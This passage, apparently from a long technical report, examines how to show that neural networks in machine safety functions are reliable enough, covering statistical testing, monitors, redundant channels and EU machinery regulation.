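The camera takes many pictures of each person, so counting every frame as a test can overstate the amount of testing. At 25 frames a second, 100,000 frames are just over an hour of video. If the frames were independent tests with no misses, they would show a failure rate below one in 21,700. But if each approach lasts ten seconds, the frames cover only 400 approaches, which can show only that the miss rate is below one in 87 approaches. The evidence is weaker still if the same 20 employees made all 400.

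Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that measures the effect of such dependence. Let p again be the chance of failure on a test, and let r be the chance that a failure follows directly after another failure. The probability of passing n tests is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If the tests are independent, r equals p and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A network with p = 0.001 then has a 1% chance of passing 4,600 tests. If r is 0.99, so that failures come in runs of about 100, the same network has a 95% chance of passing those tests. If r is 1, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

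Salako and Zhao also calculated how confident a cautious assessor should be if they give a 5% probability to such positive dependence. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run of successes can be a sign that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures. The result describes the worst case that the assessor's doubts allow. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by counting each person's approach once and choosing the people, clothing and lighting at random.

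### Labels and the stop-sign example

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with a network that looks for stop signs on German roads. The tests must show with 99.99% confidence that the network misses fewer than one sign in 500. It passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 test pictures of stop signs.

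By the formula above, 4,600 pictures without a miss would support the same claim, but the 100,000-picture test is much less likely to fail a good network. A network that misses one sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 1% chance of getting through 4,600 pictures without a miss. In 100,000 pictures it would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

Both tests assume correct labels. Kläs and colleagues suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong and, as a worst case, that every wrong label hides a miss. The network then has to miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs. Under this assumption, developers with one wrong label in 1,000 can't show a miss rate under one in 1,000 however much they test, so they can't reach SIL 3 even for rare demands. Wrong labels matter less in staged approaches, because the testers know that a person is there.

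The example also allows for use outside the intended conditions, such as a drive into France. If this accounts for 0.05% of cases and the network always fails in them, the miss rate shown by testing has to be below 0.0015 instead of 0.002. A detector that recognises some of the misses in service raises the permitted miss rate. Here it catches 85 out of about 200 misses, which is enough to claim at the required confidence that it catches at least 30%, and the permitted rate rises to about 0.0021. However, the 0.05% comes partly from expert judgement, and the test pictures can't confirm it.

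### Retraining after the test

All this evidence concerns one set of weights. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to software restarts the count, unless the developers can justify why the earlier results still apply. With ordinary code, developers may be able to show that a change affects only one function, but retraining can change any of a network's weights.

The developers can save the test pictures and run the new version on them, which may take only hours. But the pictures lose their value as tests once they influence the network. If the developers find the kneeling worker among the misses, add his picture to the training data and test again, the new network's success on that picture is little evidence that it will detect other kneeling workers.

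The same applies if the developers keep retraining the network until a version passes. Suppose that each version misses one person in 1,000 and so has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,600 approaches. If the versions fail on unrelated people, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 63%. To test fairly, the developers therefore need either fresh pictures for each version they seriously consider or a single final test that they can't repeat. If they update the network every month, they have little time to collect evidence from each version in service.

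### Counting what engineers already believe

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this evidence without assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. They state only a partial belief, and the method assumes the least favourable case that fits it. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to neural networks. The initial belief comes from development work, such as proofs of robustness, and operating data then strengthens it.

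Suppose the engineers are confident to a degree θ that the network fails with probability ε or less, and they want to show that it fails less often than p. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly ε if they are right and just above p if they are wrong. After n tests without a failure, their confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the vessel's p of 0.0005, let ε be 0.0001 and θ be 90%. It then takes about 6,000 tests to reach 99% confidence, compared with 9,200 by the ordinary formula. If θ is only 50%, it takes about 11,500. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. The ordinary formula limits the chance that a bad network passes, whereas the Bayesian figure is the engineers' probability that this network is good enough.)

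The saving is modest even for engineers who start 90% sure that the network is five times better than it needs to be. A stronger belief would save more, but it would need strong evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993. It is hard to see where this evidence would come from for a deep network, because proofs of robustness cover small changes to stored pictures, not pictures of new people. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the tests are independent and that the mix of inputs stays the same, and they list justifying these assumptions among the open problems.

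### Concentrating on rare conditions

Engineers can also divide the inputs into groups and estimate each group separately. The network's failure probability is then

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ

where w is how often a group occurs and q is how often the network fails in it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability model on this idea. Around an input, they estimate what proportion of small variations the network gets wrong, which is more useful here than knowing only whether a single wrong one exists. They then take into account how often such inputs occur in service. Their case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

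Dividing the inputs greatly reduces the testing needed for rare conditions. Suppose smoke is present in one approach out of 10,000, and the engineers give smoke half of the machine's limit of one miss in ten million. The network can then miss no more than one person in 2,000 in smoke, which takes 9,200 staged approaches to show. Waiting for that many people to approach in smoke by chance would mean watching 92 million approaches. But the other half of the limit has to cover ordinary conditions, which make up nearly all approaches, and showing that the network meets it there takes 92 million approaches without a miss. The robustness estimates would have to replace most of those tests, and for pictures they provide little information about people who look different from the ones in the tests.

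Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs further by steering a simulator towards failures. Suppose one simulated approach in 100 scores below 0.9, one in 100 of those scores below 0.7, and one in 100 of those scores below 0.5, which means the arm keeps moving. The miss rate is the product, one in a million. Ordinary simulation would take about 100 million runs to produce 100 misses. The engineers can instead run 10,000 approaches, keep the 100 or so that score below 0.9, run 10,000 variations of these, and do the same with those that score below 0.7. This takes only about 30,000 runs.

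The method works well if the scores fall gradually as conditions get worse, as they might when a lamp slowly fails. It can overlook the kneeling worker in the grey coat if his score of 0.01 isn't close to any of the poor scores that the search follows. The calculated rate also depends on how well the simulator matches real conditions. If the simulator never produces a worker hidden behind cardboard, or produces smoke too rarely, the rate will be wrong however many runs there are.

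### The TÜV SÜD and QuantPi partnership

Certification companies have begun to build services on statistical tests. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has announced a partnership with QuantPi, which makes a platform for testing AI systems. According to the announcement, the platform describes a system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits, and does not need access to the model's parameters or training data. QuantPi runs it under a quality system aligned with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. Manufacturers are meant to use the results as evidence when they apply for certification. The initial focus is on robots and regulated industrial products.

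This could give manufacturers a repeatable form of evidence that a certifier has agreed in advance to consider, which they currently lack. But the announcement doesn't give enough information to judge how strong that evidence is. It doesn't state the number of tests, a confidence level, a failure rate for any product or a SIL, and it doesn't explain how QuantPi selects test inputs or checks the labels.

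The formula still applies to a method that treats the network as a black box. For the machine with the camera, such a method would need 46 million independent approaches without a miss, or a further assumption that reduces the number. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that the surroundings in which such robots work are hard to model and test fully. A confidence limit calculated from unrepresentative tests could be far too low, even though it would be repeatable and traceable.

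### The levels that testing alone can reach

Testing gives the strongest evidence for functions with rare demands and a few measured inputs, such as the vessel's. Engineers can simulate tens of thousands of demands in a day and check every answer automatically, so they can run enough tests for SIL 3, and even the 46,000 needed for SIL 4. How well the simulated pressures match real ones then limits the reliability they can claim. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

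For a camera with rare demands, such as the one over the fenced machine, SIL 1 is realistic. It takes 44 staged entries without a miss, and the developers can run several hundred to allow for a few failures. SIL 2 takes 459 entries without a miss, or about 38 hours at five minutes each. This is possible if the developers can find enough different people and know which postures, clothes and lighting to include. Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone from SIL 2 upwards. SIL 3 would take 4,600 entries, or about ten weeks of full-time work, and a small error in the mix of people could outweigh the evidence from the extra tests.

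The required failure rate is much harder to show when demands are frequent or continuous. Testing takes about six months on 100 machines for SIL 1 and about six months on 1,000 machines for SIL 2. The network must stay unchanged throughout, and there must be a reliable way to notice every miss. Few makers of industrial machines could arrange the SIL 2 test. A carmaker with a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would collect the 46 million hours needed for SIL 3 in about seven weeks, so the number of hours alone doesn't rule out testing. But the carmaker would have to detect every miss across the fleet, and its next software update could reset the count to zero.

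## Whether a conventional safety layer can make up for the network

Engineers who can't show by proof or testing that a network fails rarely enough can still add a reliable conventional safety layer around it. If a simple device stops a robot arm whenever the network misses a person, the network's failure rate matters much less. TR 5469 recommends designing an architecture that tolerates failures rather than trying to improve the AI alone.

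### One demand through the architecture

TR 5469 describes three measures that designers can use separately or together: a simple non-AI backup, limits on what the network may command, and several networks with combined outputs. Myklebust and colleagues fit all three into one safety function. The examples in the table come from the camera-equipped machine, which now also has the laser scanner.

| Part | Task | Example |
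| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | Propose an output | Three networks each propose a speed for the arm |
| Voting | Combines the proposals | The speed that at least two networks propose wins |
| Limiting logic | Keeps the output within a safe range | Half speed at most if the scanner detects anything within two metres |
| Supervisor | Compares the outputs with the safe range and operates a switch | Switches to the backup if anything comes within one metre |
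| Backup | Brings the machine to a safe state and does little else | Cuts the power to the arm |

Suppose the worker in the grey coat walks towards the arm. At four metres, two networks fail to detect him and output full speed, while the third outputs half speed. The vote gives full speed, and the limiting logic allows it because nothing is within two metres. At 1.8 metres, the logic cuts the speed to half, although two networks still output full speed. At one metre, the supervisor operates the switch, the backup cuts the power, and a brake stops the arm. In the vessel, the backup would close the shutdown valve.

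The worker is unhurt because of the scanner, the limiting logic, the supervisor, the switch and the brake; the networks contributed nothing to his safety. If the voting rule had selected the lowest proposed speed, the arm would have slowed at four metres, but it would also slow whenever any one of the three networks mistook a pallet for a person.

Limits can also be too tight. If the logic halved the speed for anything within five metres, the arm would slow for every passing pallet, and the owner would gain nothing from networks that can tell pallets from people. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make the whole system behave like the limiter.

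Niclas Flehmig, who presented part of Myklebust and colleagues' talk, proposes two more components. A monitoring component tracks the network's inputs, internal activity and outputs, and reports signs of drift or declining performance to the supervisor. In his version, the supervisor should be a person, so that people can trust the application. An updating component retrains the network offline, under the supervisor's control, and supplies a new version that has been verified again. Retraining deals with fading paint and new cameras, but each update discards most of the test evidence for the old weights.

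### The Simplex design and the time to switch

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one predates deep networks. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a high-performance controller runs the process while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

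Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, analyse a similar arrangement for a plant that has no separate safety function. An AI controls the process, and a monitor can return control to the plant's older control program. The designers must show that the monitor switches before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old program then keeps it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail. None of these claims concerns the quality of the AI, so the AI could keep learning in service.

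Whether the monitor can switch in time depends on how fast the process changes. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 32 bar and must never exceed 40, and the old program needs ten seconds to stop a pressure rise. If the AI can raise the pressure by at most 0.2 bar a second, the monitor can wait until 38 bar. If the AI can raise it by 1 bar a second, the monitor has to switch at 30 bar, below the normal pressure, so the AI would never be in control. For systems that respond with a delay, TR 5469 points to control barrier functions, a mathematical method for finding states in which the backup can still keep the system safe.

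Winther and Fredriksen would rather keep an independent safety function as well. An error by the AI then at worst triggers that function, which they regard as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. But the more often the AI triggers the function, the more chances the function has to fail, as in the earlier example of a network controlling the vessel's pressure. Their safety argument requires only that the AI and the monitor do not affect the safety function, so it should also require a limit on the number of demands on that function.

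### Why two channels can fail on the same demands

A channel is a complete path from a sensor to a decision. Suppose a network fails on 10% of demands and a second channel on 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1% of demands. But some demands may be hard for both, for example because thick smoke affects both sensors. Let 2% of demands be hard, keep the overall failure rates the same, and assume that the failures are independent within each group:

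| Demands | Share | Network fails | Second channel fails | Both fail, as a share of all demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 2% | 80% | 40% | 0.64% |
| Other | 98% | 8.6% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.66% |

Both channels now fail together on about 0.66% of demands, more than six times the rate if their failures were independent. The second channel alone fails on 1%, so adding the network removes only a third of its failures instead of nine tenths. Each channel's overall failure rate is the same in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference from those rates alone.

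Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the model behind this calculation. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program for the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it, which serves as a measure of the input's difficulty. If a designer picks two programs at random, then

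P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over the inputs that occur in service and Var is the variance. The first term is the answer for independent failures, and the variance adds to it. Failures are independent only if practically all inputs are equally difficult, even when the programmers never speak to each other. If the population consisted of networks like the one in the table, two of them would both fail on 2% of demands instead of 1%.

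*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, credits Littlewood and Miller with extending this model in 1989 to channels that teams develop by different methods. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance (Cov) is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, as in the table, but it can be negative if different inputs are hard for each. If a different 2% of demands are hard for the second channel, with the other numbers unchanged, both channels fail on only 0.09% of demands, slightly fewer than with independent failures. Designers should therefore look for a second channel whose difficult cases are easy for the first. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. For the camera, a pressure-sensitive floor mat would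 probably help more than a second team of programmers, because the mat doesn't depend on light.

Voting among similar networks can make failure more likely on the hard demands. If three networks from the same population vote by majority, the vote fails when at least two of them fail, with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. On the hard demands, where θ is 0.8, voting raises the failure rate from 80% to 90%. It still reduces the overall rate from 10% to 3.8%, because it helps with the easier demands. Adding more networks would reduce the overall rate further, but only to about 2%, since the majority would almost certainly be wrong on the hard demands. If one detection out of three is enough to stop the arm, the overall rate falls to about 1.1%, but spurious trips become more frequent. If the networks failed independently, this rate would be 0.1%.

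Programs written by AI also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that coding agents wrote using various models and programming languages. At least two programs failed in 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. These were ordinary programs, so the ratio may differ for trained networks.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much, because the dependence between their failures is hard to measure. To estimate how often the second channel fails when the network does, engineers need many demands on which the network has failed, which testing seldom produces. Testing can also change this rate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging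 makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If developers correct both channels using the same pictures, the remaining failures will tend to involve people missing from those pictures.

### Scores for unusual inputs

A run-time monitor can also try to recognise when a picture is too unusual for the network and stop the arm. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The monitor calculates a score for each picture and raises an alarm if the score is beyond a threshold. These are the main kinds of score:

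| Score | What it measures | Why it can miss an unusual picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | The network's confidence in its chosen category | Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar pictures |
| Energy | The combined size of the totals for all categories | An unusual picture can also produce large totals |
| Distance | How far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training pictures | The network may not represent the difference at all |
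| Reconstruction | How badly a model of ordinary pictures redraws part of the picture | The model may redraw an unusual object well |
| Disagreement | How much the outputs of several networks differ | All the networks may make the same error |

The energy score reflects the overall size of the totals, which confidence does not. With two categories, totals of 10 and 2 give the same confidence as totals of 3 and −5, because the lead is 8 in both cases. The energy score depends on ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂), which is about 10 for the first pair and about 3 for the second, so it can flag the second picture as unusual. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a reconstruction method called LMD, which hides part of a picture and uses a generative model to fill in the gap. The model was trained only on ordinary pictures, so it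 tends to replace unusual content with something ordinary. The score is the difference between the original picture and the reconstruction.

Researchers evaluate a score on a mixture of ordinary and unusual pictures. One common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual picture scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another measure, the FPR95, is the share of unusual pictures the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ordinary ones.

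A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unusual pictures. If the scores of ordinary and unusual pictures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary pictures catches only half of the unusual ones. The AUROC also depends on which unusual pictures the researchers chose for the test. A detector that flags photographs of house numbers as unusual may still miss a picture of a worker behind a sheet of cardboard.

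Flehmig and colleagues note that a detector cannot learn to separate ordinary from unusual inputs if the two overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. For example, a dark shape at the edge of a picture could be the shadow of a crane or a person under a tarpaulin. Suppose such shapes appear in 1% of ordinary pictures and 30% of unusual ones, and nothing else distinguishes these pictures. A detector that flags the shapes raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary pictures, while one that ignores them misses 30% of unusual pictures.

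The monitor also checks for unusual pictures, not wrong outputs, so it may raise an alarm when the network correctly detects a person in a new yellow jacket and raise none when the network misses someone in ordinary clothes. Flehmig and colleagues accept that an alarm alone doesn't show what a new input will lead to. They add a second layer that shows the operator what is happening inside the AI, but this layer depends on explanation methods that are unreliable for rare inputs.

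The monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the network. TR 5469 gives the example of a second, simpler network that learns from the first one's outputs and predicts how far to trust them. If no training picture shows a worker behind cardboard, neither network has been trained on that case. TR 5469 therefore asks developers who build a monitor with AI to justify how independent it is of the network.

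### The cost of false alarms

At ten frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames, it raises 360 false alarms an hour before any filtering. At the FPR95 threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary frames, it would raise 1,800.

Designers can filter the alarms by making the arm stop only after three flagged frames in a row. If the frames were independent, false alarms would stop the arm about once in 28 hours. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a shadow that triggers the detector may remain for five seconds. The 360 flagged frames would then come in about seven runs of 50, and the arm would stop about seven times an hour. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a person walks about 30 centimetres.

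Without filtering, an owner who will tolerate one false stop a week needs a false-alarm rate below one in six million frames. At that threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about three unusual pictures in 1,000. A better score or a good filter would improve on this, and the machine could slow the arm instead of stopping it, which would make each false alarm less disruptive. But the designers have to report the detection rate at a threshold the owner will use, because a monitor that catches 95% of unusual pictures in a test offers little protection if the owner then raises the threshold.

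### When the conventional layer is sufficient

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a design for such a system for filling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. A conventional shutdown system closes the valves automatically when its sensors detect this concentration, and is meant to meet the required SIL on its own. The AI gives the operators a forecast so that they can turn on ventilation or reduce the flow before a costly shutdown is needed.

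Seven small networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model then predicts how the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty. An input guard with hand-written rules rejects missing values, wrong formats and readings that never change, and a monitor is meant to flag unusual inputs. The forecast uses the same sensors as the shutdown system, but it can't command any valve.

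In tests with data from releases in a 5.8-metre channel, the forecast was wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen. That is more than half of the 4% limit, so the forecast would be a poor replacement for the shutdown system's simple comparison. It could still give a useful early warning. Flehmig and colleagues believe data-driven models cannot achieve the failure rates that safety functions require, and they keep the AI strictly advisory.

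They place the forecast at usage level D in TR 5469, which is for AI that can't affect the safety function. Level C seems to fit better, because it covers AI that changes the number of demands, and the forecast is meant to reduce the number of shutdowns.

The safety calculation would be the same without the network, so the network is in effect not part of the safety function. Owners who want fewer interruptions may be satisfied with that, and for them the dispute over whether to allow networks in safety functions has little practical importance.

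### When no conventional layer can judge the situation

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines an AI component that estimates a car battery's charge. Overcharging can lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. A simple monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the AI's estimate, so the designers can assign the safety requirement to the monitor. If no such monitor can cover the hazard, the AI component must meet part of the requirement itself.

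The monitor works because voltage and temperature indicate the danger directly. Similarly, if a network's estimate of the vessel's pressure jumps by 20 bar in a tenth of a second, a simple program can reject it as physically impossible. But for the person detector, "no person" is a plausible output at any moment. A monitor could catch an error only by detecting the person, which nobody could write a conventional program to do.

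The laser scanner avoids this problem by stopping the arm for anything within a metre, whether or not it is a person. If pallets have to pass that close to the arm, the owner must again rely on the network to tell them from people.

Winther and Fredriksen believe that designers often use AI for safety functions that conventional technology could handle. For cars, they suggest a cable in the road for staying in lane, and radar or laser sensors with simple rules for avoiding collisions. But most roads have no cable, and a car with a simple rule to brake for every object may brake for a plastic bag on a motorway, where a sudden stop can cause a crash.

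Robots that run on large general-purpose models pose a harder problem, because their designers can't list every dangerous action in advance. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a separate safety layer that every command must pass through. The layer has several kinds of monitor and can change or block commands. It can reliably enforce a speed limit, but to determine whether a hot pan can safely be left on a table, it would have to detect whether a child is in the room, and the detector would probably be another network.

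A partly effective conventional layer still lowers the reliability that the network needs. Suppose the machine is allowed to miss one person in ten million, and a heat sensor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, the network can miss one person in 100,000. But if the heat sensor misses 40% of the people whom the network misses, perhaps because both have trouble with thick coats, the network can miss only one in four million. The designers therefore need evidence of how often the heat sensor detects people whom the network misses, and a network this good would provide very few such cases.

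### A person as the backup

In the design by Myklebust and colleagues, the supervisor and the backup can both be people, but at the machine a person has hardly any time to step in. Someone walking towards the machine at 1.6 metres a second gets from five metres away to one metre away in 2.5 seconds. In that time, an operator would have to be looking at the right screen, notice that the arm hasn't slowed down, and press the stop button.

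Operators have more time in the hydrogen example, where Flehmig and colleagues expect decisions within minutes. In the experiments, the concentration rose for about 50 to 100 seconds and then levelled off. The system needs the first ten seconds to estimate the leak, so the operator has at most about a minute and a half before the concentration levels off, and less if it reaches 4% sooner. That may be enough time to turn on a fan if the operator has agreed in advance when to do so, but it is very little time to check the forecast.

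A wrong forecast can also mislead an operator who relies on it. The seven networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram a second because their training data contained few leaks of that size, so the forecast would falsely reassure operators during the worst leaks. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to act cautiously when the uncertainty is high, and the system can flag cases where the networks disagree. But networks with the same gap in their training data may agree on the same low estimate, so the automatic shutdown has to remain in place.

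False alarms make people less reliable too. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is truly unusual, and the detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. At 10 frames per second, the operator gets about 360 false alarms and three or four real ones an hour. More than 99% of the alarms are false, so an operator who checks them may soon stop looking. When there are very few alarms, attention wanders instead, as it did with the operator of the test car in Tempe.

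People are better suited to the slower decisions in Flehmig's design, such as whether to take a drifting network out of service or approve a retrained one. An engineer can spend days on these and look at evidence the network never receives, such as maintenance records and reports from workers on the floor.

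## What regulators accept in machinery, aviation, railways and nuclear power

Manufacturers want to sell neural networks for safety functions now, so regulators have had to decide what to accept before anyone has established whether a network can meet a strict SIL. European machinery law will allow a network that stops a machine if an independent body has assessed the network. Aviation authorities are preparing rules for networks that assist people. The European standard for railway software advises against machine learning in safety functions, and nuclear regulators have so far published principles for AI but no rules.

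### A network that stops a machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027. An annex lists, in two parts, the products that need more than the usual assessment. The laser scanner belongs in Part B, with other protective devices that detect people. Its manufacturer may assess it without an outside body if the design follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements.

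Part A includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can never assess these components alone and must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such work. The European Parliament counts six categories under this rule, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered tools.

The manufacturer can choose among three procedures: the notified body examines the design as a type and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system, or the notified body examines each unit separately. If a machine builder puts its own network into a machine, the notified body assesses only that safety system. Type examination fits badly with monthly retraining, because the manufacturer has to report any change that may affect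 safety, and the notified body may have to examine the network again.

Under the Regulation, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both of these example conditions apply to the person detector. The European Commission can later move a category from Part A to Part B, so manufacturers may get an easier assessment route once good standards exist.

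The Regulation does not set a failure rate. It requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this would rule out any detector that ever misses a person. But where the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet an objective, the Regulation requires them to come as close as possible. Standards set the failure rates, using either SILs or performance levels (PLs), a similar scale for machinery that runs from a to e. PL d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2.

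A notified body therefore has to decide for itself what evidence about a network is good enough. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, names quality management, risk management and technical documentation as areas where the law sets specific requirements for this assessment. A manufacturer could meet all of these requirements and still be unable to show that the camera misses fewer than one person in ten million.

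### Networks that have stopped learning

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term seems to mean a network that keeps learning in service, which would exclude the camera's network because its weights are fixed. In an unofficial reading, the testing company Intertek (2025) concludes that the term also covers fixed networks, because their behaviour evolved during training. Another unofficial reading, *Control systems in the new regulation* in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties that identify the products needing certification.

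Under the narrow reading, Part A would oddly require notified bodies to assess networks that keep changing, but not the fixed networks that manufacturers want to sell. The Regulation already forbids a machine to alter its own settings or rules where that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Fixed networks might still need outside assessment. As a device that detects people, the camera would fall into Part B, and its manufacturer could do without a notified body only if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. For a network, those requirements would include whatever the standards demand in place of code review.

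The Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation that might settle the question. According to a page by the compliance software maker IBF Solutions, *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These did not include the draft on AI-supported safety functions, because its editors had not yet agreed on it. The guide won't be binding, but without it each notified body will have to interpret the term on its own.

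### The Digital Omnibus and the objections to it

The person detector would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery out of the group of products that the high-risk rules cover directly and into a group whose own laws are meant to contain equivalent rules. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, robustness and human oversight, as well as on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

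The official reason is that the two laws might overlap, and that the machinery sector needs simpler rules suited to its products. Industry had pressed for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology lobby group, welcomed the end of double assessment and claimed this would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year.

The European Trade Union Confederation set out its objections in Social Europe. It describes a forklift truck whose network fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, the driver has to stop the truck, and there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work, that workers now face two years without equivalent protection, and that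 nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards.

Their first point is good. The Omnibus itself describes how manufacturers can assess AI risks within their existing risk and quality systems, so manufacturers could have avoided at least part of the duplication under the old arrangement.

The two-year gap is only partly due to the move. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI rules no later than those products. But the Commission could be late, because it still has to write the machinery rules, while the rules for lifts are already law and will take effect without further action. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the effect will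 depend on what the delegated acts contain.

In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy to record data about the decisions of their safety software, and manufacturers must keep the data available for a year. If the forklift counts as such a machine, there would be a record of its failure to detect the colleague. But the Regulation requires this record only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to a national authority, so a workers' safety representative might never see it. The Regulation also has no rules on training data as specific as those in the AI Act.

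As a stopgap, if manufacturers follow standards written for the AI Act, authorities will presume that their products meet the machinery law's requirements for high-risk AI. The unions object that standards can only explain how to meet requirements the law already sets. The machinery law will have few such requirements for high-risk AI until the delegated acts add them. The standards are also late, which was one reason for the Omnibus.

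The unions still worry about the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus rewrote. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. An explanatory passage excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, convenience or performance, and lets the provider determine the purpose. A forklift maker that described its emergency brake as driver assistance would find that hard to defend, because the brake exists to prevent injuries, and the European Commission gives computer vision that detects human presence as an example of a safety function in machinery. It is less clear whether a network that only displays a warning to the driver is a safety component.

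### Certified cameras

A few companies already advertise certificates for cameras that use AI. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) announced a functional safety certificate for its camera sensor at SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Invanta calls the sensor the first of its kind in the world to be certified. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine or keeps it from starting, so it performs a safety function rather than only giving a warning.

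Invanta says the certificate is for the sensor, but that wording leaves its scope unclear. A buyer needs to know whether it covers the whole path from the lens to the stop signal, including the network's failures to detect people, or only the electronics, diagnostics and development process, with the network's accuracy left to a separate specification.

SIL 1 is also much easier to reach behind a rarely entered fence than on a machine that people approach ten times an hour, where it allows only one miss in a million approaches. If Invanta's certificate covers such frequent approaches and includes the network's misses, it must rest on a very large test or on some other argument for the miss rate. The certificate doesn't show that assessors will accept a network at SIL 2, where the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI.

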